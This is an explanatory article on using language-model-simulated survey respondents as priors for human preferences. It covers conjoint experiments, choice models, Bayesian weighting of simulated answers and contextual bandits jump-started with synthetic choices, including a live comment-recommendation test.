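# Simulated survey respondents as priors for human preferences, and where their choices differ from people's

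## Preference surveys, choice models and simulated respondents

A simulated respondent is a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) answering a survey as a described person or population would. A researcher writes a short description, such as "a middle-aged commuter who travels second class", adds the question, and records the model's answer. Collecting hundreds of answers this way takes minutes and costs very little, while surveying real people takes much longer and costs more. Researchers have tried the method on elections, product prices and transport, and they disagree about how much to trust the results.

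A modest use of simulated answers is as a prior, the probability distribution that an analyst assigns to an unknown quantity before seeing any data on it. The posterior is the distribution after the data have updated it. Priors matter most in a cold start, when a system has to act before it has any data on a user or a task. For example, a travel app has to recommend a route to a new customer. A roughly accurate simulation improves the first recommendations. If the simulation is wrong, real answers are needed to correct the error, and how many depends on how much confidence the analyst placed in the simulation.

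### Finding out what people want

Preference elicitation means working out what people want from their answers or choices. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, treat it as a trade-off between the time and mental effort a person spends and how accurately a system can then predict that person's choices. Simply asking people what they want takes little effort but leaves some of their preferences unclear. In their example, someone who enjoys tennis articles might follow the professional tour or might just want a better serve. Asking about one feature at a time does not reveal how much of it people would give up for another. For example, nearly everyone wants trains to be both faster and cheaper.

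A conjoint experiment makes respondents trade one attribute of an option against another. Suppose a railway wants to know what its passengers would pay for a shorter journey. Each respondent chooses between two tickets. Each ticket is a profile with two attributes, travel time and fare, and each attribute takes one of a few levels, here 60, 75 or 90 minutes and 25, 30 or 40 francs. A computer draws the levels at random, and the respondent repeats the task, usually about five times, with new draws. Because the levels are random, fast tickets are no more expensive on average than slow ones, so the analyst can isolate the effect of speed by comparing how often people pick 60-minute and 90-minute tickets. If people pick 62% of the 60-minute tickets they see and 38% of the 90-minute ones, the average marginal component effect of the shorter journey is 24 percentage points.

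Conjoint surveys spread from marketing to political science, where researchers have used them to study preferences about candidates, housing developments, immigrants and climate agreements. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 14,000 conjoint surveys a year.

### From choices to weights and prices

The shares describe only the tickets in the survey. To predict choices among other tickets, the analyst fits a choice model, here the multinomial logit:

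P(j) = exp(x_j·b) / Σ_l exp(x_l·b)

In this formula, x_j is the list of option j's attribute values, and b is the list of weights a person or population places on them. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives the option's utility, x_j·b. The exponential turns every utility into a positive number, and dividing by the sum over all options l makes the probabilities add up to one. In the model, each option's appeal also has a random part that the analyst cannot observe, so the formula gives probabilities rather than certain choices.

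If passengers' weights are −0.02 per minute and −0.04 per franc, a 60-minute trip at 30 francs has a utility of −1.2 − 1.2 = −2.4, and a 90-minute trip at 25 francs has a utility of −1.8 − 1.0 = −2.8. The formula predicts that about 60% of passengers take the fast train. If the fast fare rises to 40 francs, both utilities equal −2.8 and passengers split evenly. They therefore value 30 minutes at 15 francs, or 30 francs an hour.

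That figure is their willingness to pay for time. It is the ratio of the two weights, 0.02 divided by 0.04, or half a franc per minute saved. The same division works for any attribute. For example, dividing the weight for a window seat by the size of the price weight gives the most a passenger would pay in extra fare to sit by the window.

Doubling both weights would leave willingness to pay unchanged but raise the first prediction from 60% to 69%. The ratio of the weights gives the trade-off and their overall size shows how reliably people act on it, so a simulation can reproduce the trade-off well and still get the reliability badly wrong.

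Weights also differ between people, and *mixed* logit models allow for this. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025), for instance, uses a model in which each attribute's weight follows a normal distribution across respondents. Estimating one person's weights is harder, because that person may complete only a few tasks, and with so little data the estimate depends largely on the prior.

### How a simulation works, and where the idea came from

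A persona is the description of a person that the researcher gives the model. It can be a list of demographic facts or much more detailed. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built five personas for each of 1,052 US adults: one from demographics, one from a paragraph the person had written, one from survey answers, one from the transcript of a two-hour interview, and one from the interview and survey together. Each prompt contained the persona, an instruction to imitate that person, and the question. The researcher can then have the model answer once or many times, or obtain a probability for each possible answer.

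*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) made the idea of simulated survey respondents widely known. The researchers, political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University, used GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. They turned the records of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a major US survey, into first-person backstories covering traits such as race, gender, age, ideology and party. Each backstory ended with an unfinished sentence about whom the person had voted for, and the researchers recorded the probability that GPT-3 would complete it with the Republican or the Democrat. They called the result a silicon sample.

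GPT-3's average vote shares were close to the survey's. It gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the two-party vote in 2012, against 40.4% in the survey, and Donald Trump 43.2% in 2016, against 47.7%. For 2020, which came after the model's training data, it gave Trump 47.2%, against 41.2%. When the team rounded each probability to a vote, 85% to 89% of the simulated votes matched the real ones, depending on the year. Among independents in 2020, only 53% matched, barely above chance. The team had not expected the model to reproduce individuals and based its case on patterns across groups.

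Economists arrived at a similar method from economic theory. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) compared the language model to *Homo economicus*, the idealised rational person whom economists endow with preferences and place in a scenario. One experiment adapted a 1986 survey question about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of people surveyed had judged the increase unfair or very unfair. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was one of six political types, including a socialist and a libertarian, varied the new price from $16 to $100, and collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations. Answers were more critical of the increase under left-wing personas than right-wing ones, and more critical of larger increases.

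In about half of those combinations, though, all 100 answers were identical, which would be unlikely among 100 real libertarians. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) isolates the problem in models given further training to follow instructions, as chat assistants are. One such model gave the same answer in 200 separate calls. When the prompt instead asked it to describe how the answers would be distributed, it correctly put them at 70% and 30%. So the way a researcher asks for the answer can change the result as much as the persona does, and asking a model the same question repeatedly is a poor way to find out how much people differ.

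### Replacing people, starting an estimate, or adding a signal

The most ambitious use of simulated answers is to replace human respondents altogether. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual justification: a team shows that simulated and human answers agree in one study, then relies on simulated answers alone in a related one. The paper considers this unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis, and its argument applies even to accurate models. For example, a model might predict people's charitable donations almost perfectly but slightly overestimate them for one party's supporters and slightly underestimate them for the other's. These errors would cancel out in the overall average but distort the difference between the parties, which may be what the study set out to measure. The paper cites a demonstration in which labels with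 90% accuracy led to estimates with a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Companies that simulate their customers face a related problem, and Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, divide it into two errors. A simulated panel may contain too many young city dwellers, which the analyst can correct by giving them less weight. The model may also overstate how much young city dwellers want the product, which reweighting cannot correct. The silicon samples of 2022 addressed the first error by taking their backstories from a nationally representative survey, but this did not ensure that the answers were right for each backstory, as the independents showed.

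Horton and colleagues recommend a more cautious form of replacement. They would use simulations mainly for pilot work, such as checking whether a question's wording matters or choosing which of many designs to test in a real experiment, and they say the results still need to be confirmed with people.

When a simulation is used as a prior, the simulated answer enters the final estimate. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026), for example, takes a model's estimate of what a traveller would pay to save an hour, converts it into logit weights, and centres a normal distribution on them. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of any set of weights is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that those weights give to the traveller's actual choices. Before the first choice is observed, the posterior equals the prior, so the estimate depends entirely on the model, and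 each observed choice reduces that dependence.

An analyst can also treat simulated answers as auxiliary data, using a small human sample to estimate and remove the simulation's error. This depends much less on the model's accuracy than using the answers as a prior, which carries the simulation's bias into the estimate until more human answers dilute it.

### How many people a simulation counts for

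Suppose a town wants to know what share of its residents would agree to a new bus lane. A language model estimates 70%. The town then asks 50 residents, and 20 (40%) agree.

The standard way to combine the two figures is the Beta-binomial model. The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for a share because its two parameters work like counts of earlier answers: Beta(14, 6) amounts to 20 earlier respondents, 14 of whom agreed. Updating it means adding the new counts to the old ones. If the simulation puts the share at p and counts as m respondents, and k of n real people agree, the estimate is

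(m·p + k) / (m + n)

The town's answer depends heavily on m, which the data do not supply.

| Prior | Posterior | Estimated share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(21, 31) | 40.4% | 28% to 54% |
| Simulation counts as 20 people | Beta(34, 36) | 48.6% | 37% to 60% |
| Simulation counts as 200 people | Beta(160, 90) | 64.0% | 58% to 70% |

All three rows use the same 50 residents, and the last two use the same simulated figure. With the heavy prior, the town would conclude that a clear majority favours the bus lane, although most of the people it asked did not. The heavy prior also gives the narrowest interval of the three, and that interval excludes the 40% support among the residents surveyed. The town would need 500 residents answering in the same proportions to bring the estimate down to 48.6%.

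Even a light prior can improve or worsen the estimate, depending on how far the simulation is from the true share, which the town does not know in advance. If the true share were 60%, a prior worth 20 people would cut the typical error of a 50-person survey from about 7 percentage points to just under 6. If the true share were 40%, the same prior would raise the error to about 10 points.

Setting m to the number of simulated answers is a mistake. Every call to a model shares that model's errors, so 200 calls carry less information than answers from 200 people. The answers may also differ from the model's own estimate of the split. If a model gives the split as 70 to 30 but answers "agree" in all 200 calls, counting each call as a person would raise the town's estimate to 88%.

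### Measuring agreement with people

Individual accuracy is the share of questions on which a simulated person gives the same answer as the real one. It has to be compared with a baseline, such as the score from always guessing the sample's most common answer. On the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, that baseline is 59.3%. Park and colleagues found that demographic personas did only slightly better, matching people's answers 60.4% of the time (the current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5). Personas with both interview and survey material reached 72.8%, which reflects real knowledge of the individual.

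Accuracy ignores confidence, so an overconfident prior can score well on it and still do harm. Work on choice models therefore usually adds log-loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the option the person picked. Lower values are better. Suppose two forecasters each name the right option in 8 out of 10 two-way choices. One always states 80% confidence and averages a log-loss of 0.50. The other always states 99% and averages 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 from calling every choice 50–50. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens has an infinite log-loss.

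Other measures compare whole samples. The marginal distribution is the spread of answers to one question, while the joint distribution also records which answers go together. If half of a population supports a fuel tax and half supports more immigration, the supporters may be the same people or may overlap no more than by chance, and the two marginal distributions are the same either way. A planner choosing a single policy may need only the marginals, but anyone assembling a package needs the joint distribution. Park and colleagues measured both kinds of error in demographic simulations, including answers that varied too little and attitudes that correlated too strongly. Combining interviews with survey answers closed 57% of the gap in variation and 60% of the gap in correlation.

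When the same adults retook the General Social Survey questions two weeks later, they repeated their answers only 79.5% of the time. Some researchers therefore divide a simulation's accuracy by this figure, which turns 72.8% into 92%. But always guessing the most common answer scores 75% after the same division, so a normalised score needs to be compared with a baseline just as much as a raw score does.

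People answer conjoint tasks less consistently than ordinary survey questions. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published conjoint experiments and showed respondents one of the tasks again a few moments later. On average, people made the same choice 77% of the time, with a range of 73.0% to 80.7% across the studies. None of the 9,472 respondents across their surveys reported noticing the repetition. In a separate test that repeated questions about a week apart, consistency was 79.5% for conjoint tasks and between 86.7% and 97.4% for ordinary questions on similar subjects.

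This noise limits how often any simulation can match people's recorded choices. If people repeat a choice 75% of the time and their slips are independent, about 15% of recorded choices do not match their real preferences. A model that correctly predicted every real preference would appear wrong on those choices and match the other 85%, so the limit is higher than the 75% rate at which people agree with themselves.

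## Recommendations on vaccines, immigration and travel that start from simulated choices

A recommender system with no data on its users makes near-random suggestions at first. Several research teams have tried to shorten this stage by training the system on simulated choices before the first real user arrives. They test this on survey records by replaying people's choices one at a time and counting how many the system predicts incorrectly. In a survey about COVID-19 vaccines, training on simulated choices prevented roughly a tenth of the errors. In surveys about immigration and holiday destinations, it prevented few errors and in some cases caused more.

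### Bandits, regret and LinUCB

The systems in these tests are contextual bandits, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In each round, the system receives some information about a user (the context), picks one of several options (the arms) and gets a reward, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. It gets no information about the rewards the other arms would have given, so it has to divide its rounds between trying arms it has little data on (exploration) and picking the arm that looks best so far (exploitation).

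Regret is the reward the system missed by not always picking the best arm:

regret(T) = Σ_t [ r_t(best arm) − r_t(chosen arm) ]

With data from a conjoint survey that offers two options per task, regret is the number of times the system recommended the option the respondent turned down. Some of these mistakes are unavoidable because people do not choose consistently. If a system with no prior makes 350 mistakes in 1,000 rounds and 150 of them are unavoidable, a 10% cut in regret removes 35 mistakes, or 17.5% of the 200 avoidable ones.

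Most of the tests use a rule called LinUCB, short for linear upper confidence bound. It describes each combination of user and arm by a list of features x and estimates a list of weights θ̂, so that x·θ̂ predicts the reward. It then picks the arm with the highest score:

score = x·θ̂ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The matrix A records how much evidence the system has on each feature. It starts as the identity matrix I, and a second record, the vector b, starts at zero. After every round, the system adds xxᵀ to A and the reward times x to b. It estimates the weights as θ̂ = A⁻¹b. The last part of the score is a bonus for uncertainty, and α sets its size.

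Suppose LinUCB keeps a separate record for each arm, the only feature is a constant 1, and α is 1. One arm has produced 60 rewards in 99 rounds, so its estimate is 60/100 = 0.60, its bonus is 1/√100 = 0.10 and its score is 0.70. Another has produced one reward in three rounds, so its estimate is 1/4 = 0.25, its bonus is 1/√4 = 0.50 and its score is 0.75. LinUCB picks the second arm, because three rounds are too few to rule out that it is the better one.

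### Practising on synthetic choices

Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024), in *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, filled in A and b before the system had any users. They drew random users, wrote a description of each, and prompted a language model to adopt that persona and choose between two options. They used pairs because scores from 0 to 100 had come out nearly the same for every option. Because models tend to favour an option for its position in the prompt, they averaged over both orders. They then trained LinUCB on the synthetic choices as if people had made them, and afterwards updated it with real choices.

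In the first experiment, the system chose between four styles of charity email, such as formal or emotional. Training it first on answers from GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku or Mistral Small cut regret by 14% to 17% over 1,000 rounds. But GPT-4o generated the "true" preferences of the 1,000 donors, so the experiment measured how well some models predict another and is not evidence about human donors.

The second experiment used real choices made in July 2020, before COVID-19 vaccines were available. Each of 1,970 Americans chose five times between two hypothetical vaccines that differed in efficacy, side effects, country of origin and other attributes. The attributes allow 576 different vaccines, but only two are available in each round, a setup called a sleeping bandit. The features are the differences between the two vaccines, combined with facts about the respondent, so recommending vaccine A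 instead of B reverses the sign of every feature. The uncertainty bonus is therefore equal for both and cancels out. Under this formula, the synthetic choices set the starting weights and determine how slowly real choices change them.

With 10,000 synthetic users, regret after 1,000 real choices was 19% to 20% lower than from a cold start with each of the four models used to produce the answers. The advantage of the GPT-3.5 prior shrank from 19.2% after 1,000 choices to 14.9% after 2,000 and 8.1% after all 9,855, but the total number of mistakes it prevented probably kept rising. Even if the cold-start system had guessed at random for its first 1,000 choices, the prior would have prevented only about 96 mistakes over those choices. If 15% of all recorded choices are unpredictable, it prevented at least 119 over all 9,855.

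Alamdari and colleagues also withheld parts of the respondents' descriptions. After 1,000 choices, personal details alone gave a 15.3% reduction, information about COVID-19 and vaccines alone gave 14.8%, and both together gave 19.2%. The two kinds of information overlap heavily, perhaps because much of the gain comes from preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as wanting a more effective vaccine. The researchers warned that a prior too far from people's real preferences could do worse than a cold start, but they did not see this in their data.

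### Three surveys and four models

It did happen in *Jump Start or False Start?* (Bayley, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which two of the same researchers and three colleagues tested the method on the vaccine survey and two others. In one, 1,714 American adults each decided five times which of two hypothetical immigrants to admit, based on nine attributes such as education, English ability and country of origin. In the other, about 2,100 American adults each chose ten times among three US holiday destinations, based on six attributes including July temperature, travel time and how the state had voted in the presidential election. The researchers randomly dropped one of the two rejected destinations from each travel task to leave a choice between two.

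They generated synthetic choices with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, all of them old or small by the standards of late 2026. They tried 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 synthetic choices. The table shows how much the prior built from 10,000 choices reduced regret relative to a cold start, so a negative number means that the prior increased regret.

| Model | Vaccines | Immigration | Travel |
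|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.5% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 1.6 | 3.8% ± 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 10.6% ± 1.0 | −1.4% ± 2.9 | 0.8% ± 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.5% ± 1.2 | 0.0% ± 2.2 | 2.6% ± 0.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 7.1% ± 1.2 | 0.2% ± 2.1 | −2.5% ± 2.6 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over ten runs on the same respondents. They leave out the uncertainty from surveying these people and not others, so the true uncertainty is larger.

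All four priors clearly helped on vaccines. On immigration, none made a detectable difference at this size, though GPT-4o's gave a small gain of 1.8% ± 0.8 with only 1,000 synthetic choices. Qwen's prior made travel recommendations worse on average. The intervals for 1,000 synthetic choices (−1.4% ± 1.0) and 3,000 (−2.4% ± 1.9) exclude zero, while the interval for 10,000 just includes it.

The travel results are also the most fragile. Bayley and colleagues checked the version with all three destinations and found that its regret curves differed by less than 3 percentage points. That is small next to the vaccine gains, but most of the travel effects are no bigger. The prompt's statement that some states had recently passed policies that "weaken democratic principles" may also have led simulated travellers to give politics more weight than they otherwise would. The team used one fixed prompt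 per survey, so its results cannot separate the effect of this statement from what the model had learned about travellers.

### Adding errors on purpose

To find out how wrong a prior can be before it does harm, the researchers corrupted a share p of the synthetic choices, testing rates of up to 70%. They used either flipping, which reverses a choice so that A becomes B, or random replacement, which substitutes a coin toss.

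They concluded that the method tolerates random replacement well, since it did no worse than a cold start even with 70% of the answers replaced, while flipping removed the benefit at around 40% and did harm from 50%. But these percentages are not comparable, because with two options a random replacement matches the original answer half the time. Replacing a share p of the answers therefore flips only p/2 of them. Replacing 70% is equivalent to flipping 35%, and the flipping results also show a benefit at that rate. The table puts both on one scale, using GPT-4o's vaccine answers.

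| Labels flipped | Equivalent replacement rate | Reduction in regret, 1,000 synthetic choices | Reduction in regret, 10,000 synthetic choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 7.8% ± 1.3 | 11.5% ± 0.8 |
| 10% | 20% | 6.5% ± 1.1 | 10.4% ± 0.9 |
| 20% | 40% | 5.1% ± 1.5 | 9.5% ± 0.9 |
| 30% | 60% | 4.2% ± 1.7 | 7.5% ± 0.9 |
| 40% | 80% | 2.2% ± 1.8 | 3.0% ± 1.6 |
| 50% | 100% | −3.9% ± 2.0 | −7.8% ± 4.0 |
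| 60% | none | −4.8% ± 2.9 | −21.5% ± 4.6 |
| 70% | none | −7.9% ± 3.6 | −32.4% ± 2.3 |

Replacing every answer with a random one would be the same as flipping half of them, which raised regret by 7.8%. So the apparent resilience to random errors comes largely from replacing no more than 70% of the answers.

Flipping fewer than half of the answers does not change the recommendation, because it shrinks all the weights by the same factor. If the probability of choosing A is μ, flipping a share p of the answers changes it to (1−p)μ + p(1−μ) = (1−2p)μ + p, so each weight is multiplied by 1−2p. With 30% flips, the weights are 40% of their original size but keep their signs and their proportions to one another. A recommendation between two options depends only on which one scores higher, so it stays the same. The weights change sign only when more than 50% of the answers are flipped.

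For this reason, flipping is a poor model of the errors that language models make. Bayley and colleagues describe it as a model of systematic bias, but they flip every kind of choice at the same rate. A biased simulation would overstate the importance of some attributes relative to others, for example by making travellers care twice as much about a state's politics as about its weather. This would change the relative weights of the attributes, and therefore the recommendations.

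At 50%, the synthetic answers contain no information, yet they raised regret on vaccines. The system counted 10,000 random answers as 10,000 observations, which the real choices then had to outweigh. On travel, GPT-4o's answers still reduced regret at 50%, by 1.6% ± 0.9 with 3,000 choices. A reduction of one or two per cent on that survey is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers contain information about travellers' preferences.

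The researchers describe a steady decline as they added errors, but their figures for Qwen's travel answers, using 10,000 choices, rose from −2.5% with no flips to −2.1% at 30% and −0.6% at 50%. The intervals overlap, so this may be chance, but one would expect noise to make an already misleading prior less harmful.

### The prior-error term

Bayley and colleagues also derived a single quantity that measures how much harm a prior can do. Let X be a table of the synthetic choices, with a row for each choice and a column for each feature, and let y be the column of answers. Fitting the weights gives

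A₀ = XᵀX + τI and θ₀ = A₀⁻¹Xᵀy

where τ is a small constant that keeps the weights from becoming extreme. If people's true weights are θ⋆, the prior error is

B₀ = ‖θ₀ − θ⋆‖_A₀ = √[(θ₀ − θ⋆)ᵀ A₀ (θ₀ − θ⋆)]

B₀ is the distance between the simulated and the true weights, with each direction counted in proportion to the synthetic evidence on it. An error therefore counts more for an attribute that the synthetic data cover thoroughly than for one they barely cover. With N synthetic choices and a single feature that is always +1 or −1, A₀ is about N, and B₀ is about √N times the error in the weight.

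The system then learns from real choices. After t of them, its evidence matrix is V_t, which equals A₀ plus xxᵀ for every real round. Each reward is its predictable part x·θ⋆ plus some noise ξ, and substituting this into the formula for the weights gives

V_t(θ̂_t − θ⋆) = A₀(θ₀ − θ⋆) + Σ ξ_s x_s

The error that remains has one part inherited from the prior and one caused by the noise in people's choices. Measured in the norm of V_t, the inherited part can never exceed B₀, because V_t contains everything in A₀ and more. The noise part stays below a term β_t with high probability, so

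‖θ̂_t − θ⋆‖_V_t ≤ B₀ + β_t

Standard results for LinUCB bound regret over T rounds by roughly (β_T + B₀)√(Td), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. A cold start is the special case where θ₀ is zero and A₀ is the identity matrix, so its prior error is ‖θ⋆‖, the length of the true weights. The researchers conclude that a simulated prior improves on a cold start if B₀ < ‖θ⋆‖.

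Flipped labels and differences between the model's preferences and people's both increase B₀. When a share p of the labels flips and the synthetic data are plentiful, θ₀ is close to (1−2p)θ⋆, so B₀ ≈ 2p‖θ⋆‖_A₀. When the model's preferences differ from people's by a fixed shift Δ, θ₀ settles near θ⋆ + Δ, so B₀ ≈ ‖Δ‖_A₀. This can exceed the cold-start value even if no labels are flipped.

### Why more synthetic data can hurt

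Adding synthetic answers averages out the model's random errors but does not change Δ. A₀ keeps growing as answers are added, so if the shift stays the same, ten times as many choices multiply B₀ by about 3.2, the square root of ten.

With one feature, a prior built from N synthetic choices still carries N/(N+t) of the weight after t real choices. If N is 1,000, the prior's share falls to half after 1,000 real choices. If N is 10,000, its share is still 91% after 1,000 real choices and about half by the end of the vaccine survey. Real choices correct the prior this slowly because the method gives each simulated answer the same weight as a person's.

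The results fit this account. On vaccines, where GPT-4o's preferences were close to people's, raising the number of synthetic choices from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the gain from 7.8% to 11.5%. On immigration, the same increase reduced the average gain from 1.8% to 0.5%. With 70% of the vaccine labels flipped, it increased the loss from 7.9% to 32.4%. *Robustness of LLM Initialized Bandits for Recommendation Under Noisy Priors*, a related paper on the same kind of test, also reports that beyond a certain point more synthetic data can reinforce bias.

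### Does the theory predict who gains?

Bayley and colleagues estimated B₀ by fitting one set of weights to the synthetic choices and another to the human ones. The estimates ranged from 44.4 (GPT-4o) to 62.3 (Qwen) on vaccines, from 56.2 (GPT-4o) to 59.2 (Llama) on immigration, and from 26.9 (GPT-4o) to 28.9 (Qwen) on travel. In each survey, the order of the four models from smallest to largest error matched their order from best to worst result at 10,000 choices. If error and result were unrelated, the chance of three perfect matches would be about 1 in 14,000.

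Comparing the estimated errors of priors from different surveys does not show which will help more, and no general error threshold separates good priors from bad ones. The travel priors had the smallest estimated errors, but the vaccine priors gave the largest gains. Within the travel survey, a prior with an error of 28.2 gave a small gain, while one with an error of 28.9 gave a loss.

The condition B₀ < ‖θ⋆‖ was supposed to supply that threshold, but the researchers did not compute ‖θ⋆‖, the length of the weight vector. They could have estimated it from the weights they had already fitted to the human choices. The condition would probably have failed in all twelve cases. Even GPT-4o's vaccine prior, the most successful, would meet it only if that length were at least 44, which would be surprisingly large in a model where rewards run from 0 to 1.

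The condition is strict and can fail even when the prior is good. Suppose there is one feature, its true weight is 0.2, and a model produces 10,000 synthetic choices of which 10% are flipped. The starting weight is 0.16, which already leads to the right recommendation every time, while a cold start begins at zero and has to guess. Yet B₀ is 0.04 × √10,000 = 4, twenty times the cold-start value of 0.2. The condition fails because it compares upper limits on regret, and the limit for a confident prior allows for far more harm than usually occurs. For the same reason, meeting the condition would show only that the prior has the better guarantee, not that regret will be lower.

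The guarantee also requires α to be at least β_t + B₀, so that the system explores enough to recover from a bad prior. The experiments used an α of 10, which is below even the smallest estimated B₀, 26.9. So the ranking is a useful empirical finding, but the guarantee does not cover these experiments.

The larger practical problem is that estimating B₀ requires human choices, which a system at a cold start does not have. The researchers suggest developing a quick check to run before deployment. A small pilot survey could provide one, but sampling error would inflate the estimate. If the pilot covers the same kinds of choice as the synthetic data, even a perfect prior would have an estimated error of about σ√(dN/n), where d is the number of features, N the number of synthetic choices, n the number of human choices and σ the noise in each. With 50 features, 10,000 synthetic choices, 500 human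 ones and a σ of 0.5, that is about 16. An analyst would have to subtract the square of this amount from the squared estimate before judging the prior, or compare several models on the same pilot and choose the one with the lowest estimated error.

### One model at two dates

A check would also need repeating, because companies change their models. Bayley and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo answers from January–February 2025 with the September–October 2025 answers behind their main results. With 1,000 synthetic choices, the older answers cut regret on immigration by 13.0% ± 2.4 and the newer ones by 0.9% ± 0.8. On vaccines, the reduction fell from 17.6% ± 4.3 to 7.2% ± 1.3. The researchers interpret this as "alignment drift", meaning the model's simulated preferences moved away from people's.

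The figures give two reasons for caution about the reported drift. The vaccine results for 10,000 choices are identical at both dates to two decimal places, including the intervals and the corrupted versions, so they almost certainly come from the same runs and provide no evidence about drift. The results with 50% of labels flipped are a greater concern. Flipping half the labels makes them random whichever model produced them, so the two dates should give the same result. Instead, with 1,000 choices on vaccines, the older labels cut regret by 7.7% while the newer ones raised it by 0.4%. With 10,000 choices on immigration, the older labels raised regret by 17.3% and the newer ones by 4.6%. Something other than the model's preferences seems to have differed between the two sets of runs, and it could account for part of the reported drift.

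### Giving the prior less weight

The simplest remedy for a doubtful prior is to count each synthetic choice as a fraction of a human one. How small a fraction depends on the simulation's error. Suppose an analyst is estimating a share, the simulation is off by an amount e, and each human answer has variance σ². Counting the simulation as m people alongside n real ones gives an average squared error of

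(m²e² + nσ²) / (m + n)²

This is smallest when m = σ²/e², regardless of the human sample size. For an evenly split yes-or-no question, σ² is 0.25, so a simulation that is off by 10 percentage points should count as 25 people. It should count as 10,000 people only if it is off by half a percentage point.

Since nobody knows the error in advance, Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, tried to measure it as the system runs. In each round, a language model first predicts the reward of the arm that LinUCB has picked. After the real reward arrives, the model predicts what the other arms would have earned, and the system adds these predictions to its records as pseudo-observations with a weight w below 1:

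A ← A + w·xxᵀ and b ← b + w·r̂·x

where r̂ is the predicted reward. The weight depends on a running average E of the squared error in the model's predictions for the chosen arms, through w = λ·exp(−ηE). A model that predicts badly soon loses its influence.

The researchers tested the idea on news recommendation, with five candidate articles per round and GPT-4o-mini making the predictions. Over 100 rounds, LinUCB alone had a regret of 32. Adding predictions at a constant weight of 0.1 lowered it to 26, but the version with the adjustable weight had a regret of 33. These results come from a single run, and the improvement with the constant weight was six clicks.

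The numbers that Pershin and colleagues report do not support their explanation that the adjustment suppressed a useful model. With λ at 0.3, η at 10 and an average error that settled between 0.05 and 0.08, their formula gives the model a weight between 0.13 and 0.18, which is more than it had in the constant version. The real weakness may be the error measure, which can hardly distinguish knowledge of readers from knowledge of the average click rate. About 38% of rounds contained an article that the user clicked, so a random article had about a 7.6% chance of being the clicked one. A model that always predicted 7.6% would have an average squared error of about 0.07 on random articles, which is within the reported range. The running average of the error also starts at zero, so the system gives the model the most weight in the early rounds, before there is any evidence of its accuracy.

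Prompt wording made a bigger difference. Asking how likely this user was to click each article gave the result of 26. Asking what reward each arm would have produced, at the same constant weight, gave 35, worse than using no model. On a second task, deciding from coded descriptions whether mushrooms are safe to eat, both tested versions of the method increased regret.

*LLM-PriorCB* (2026) describes another variant, in which a language model estimates rewards for context-action pairs in advance and the system turns these estimates into a separate prior for each action. Its regret guarantee also weakens as the prior becomes less accurate. In tests on film ratings and on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, the variant had lower regret than plain LinUCB and the 2024 method.

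### A deployed comment recommender

Replayed surveys cannot show what happens when a prior influences which data the system collects. Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, ran a live test at the South Korean web comics company NAVER WEBTOON. The platform shows readers' comments on a comic to attract new readers, and most comments have few views to learn from.

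The system uses Thompson sampling, a randomized bandit rule. It keeps a Beta distribution for each comment's click rate, draws one random value from each distribution and shows the ten comments with the highest draws. A comment with little data has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a draw high enough to be shown, and the system can then learn how often users click on it. The system keeps separate distributions for eight groups of users, defined by gender and age.

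The researchers had GPT-4.1 score how inviting each comment was, then adjusted the score in one of two ways. A gender prior added the model's estimate of the comment's appeal to women or men. A content prior favoured comments that conveyed what was distinctive about the comic. They converted each adjusted score μ into a Beta prior equivalent to 40 views, with rounded parameters 1 + 40μ and 1 + 40(1−μ). A control group had the flat prior Beta(1, 1). Each version served about 595,000 users between 7 March and 3 April 2026.

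Users in the control group clicked on 1.82% of the comments they saw. The gender prior raised this rate by 1.5% in relative terms (95% interval −0.5% to 3.6%), which may be chance. The content prior lowered it by 5.7% (3.8% to 7.7%). Under either prior, people who clicked were slightly more likely to go on to read the comic, but neither increase was statistically significant.

Some effects were larger than the averages, in both directions. For comments with 10 to 49 earlier views, the gender prior raised the click rate by 9.5% and the content prior by 7.8%. Beyond 200 views, the gender prior's gain was only 3.1%, and the content prior did 4.2% worse than the control. The gender prior's gains came mostly from male users, and were largest among boys of 17 and under, at 13.8%. Women's click rates did not change significantly.

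Lee and colleagues conclude that the priors mainly speed up early learning, but their figures by number of views are weaker evidence for this than the overall result is. The company assigned users to the three versions at random, but the priors influenced which comments reached 10 or 200 views, so each comparison involves different comments. The content prior's overall loss was larger than its loss among the most-viewed comments, the only view group with a reported decline. This suggests that the prior also changed how often each comment appeared. Both priors did concentrate views on fewer comments than the flat prior did.

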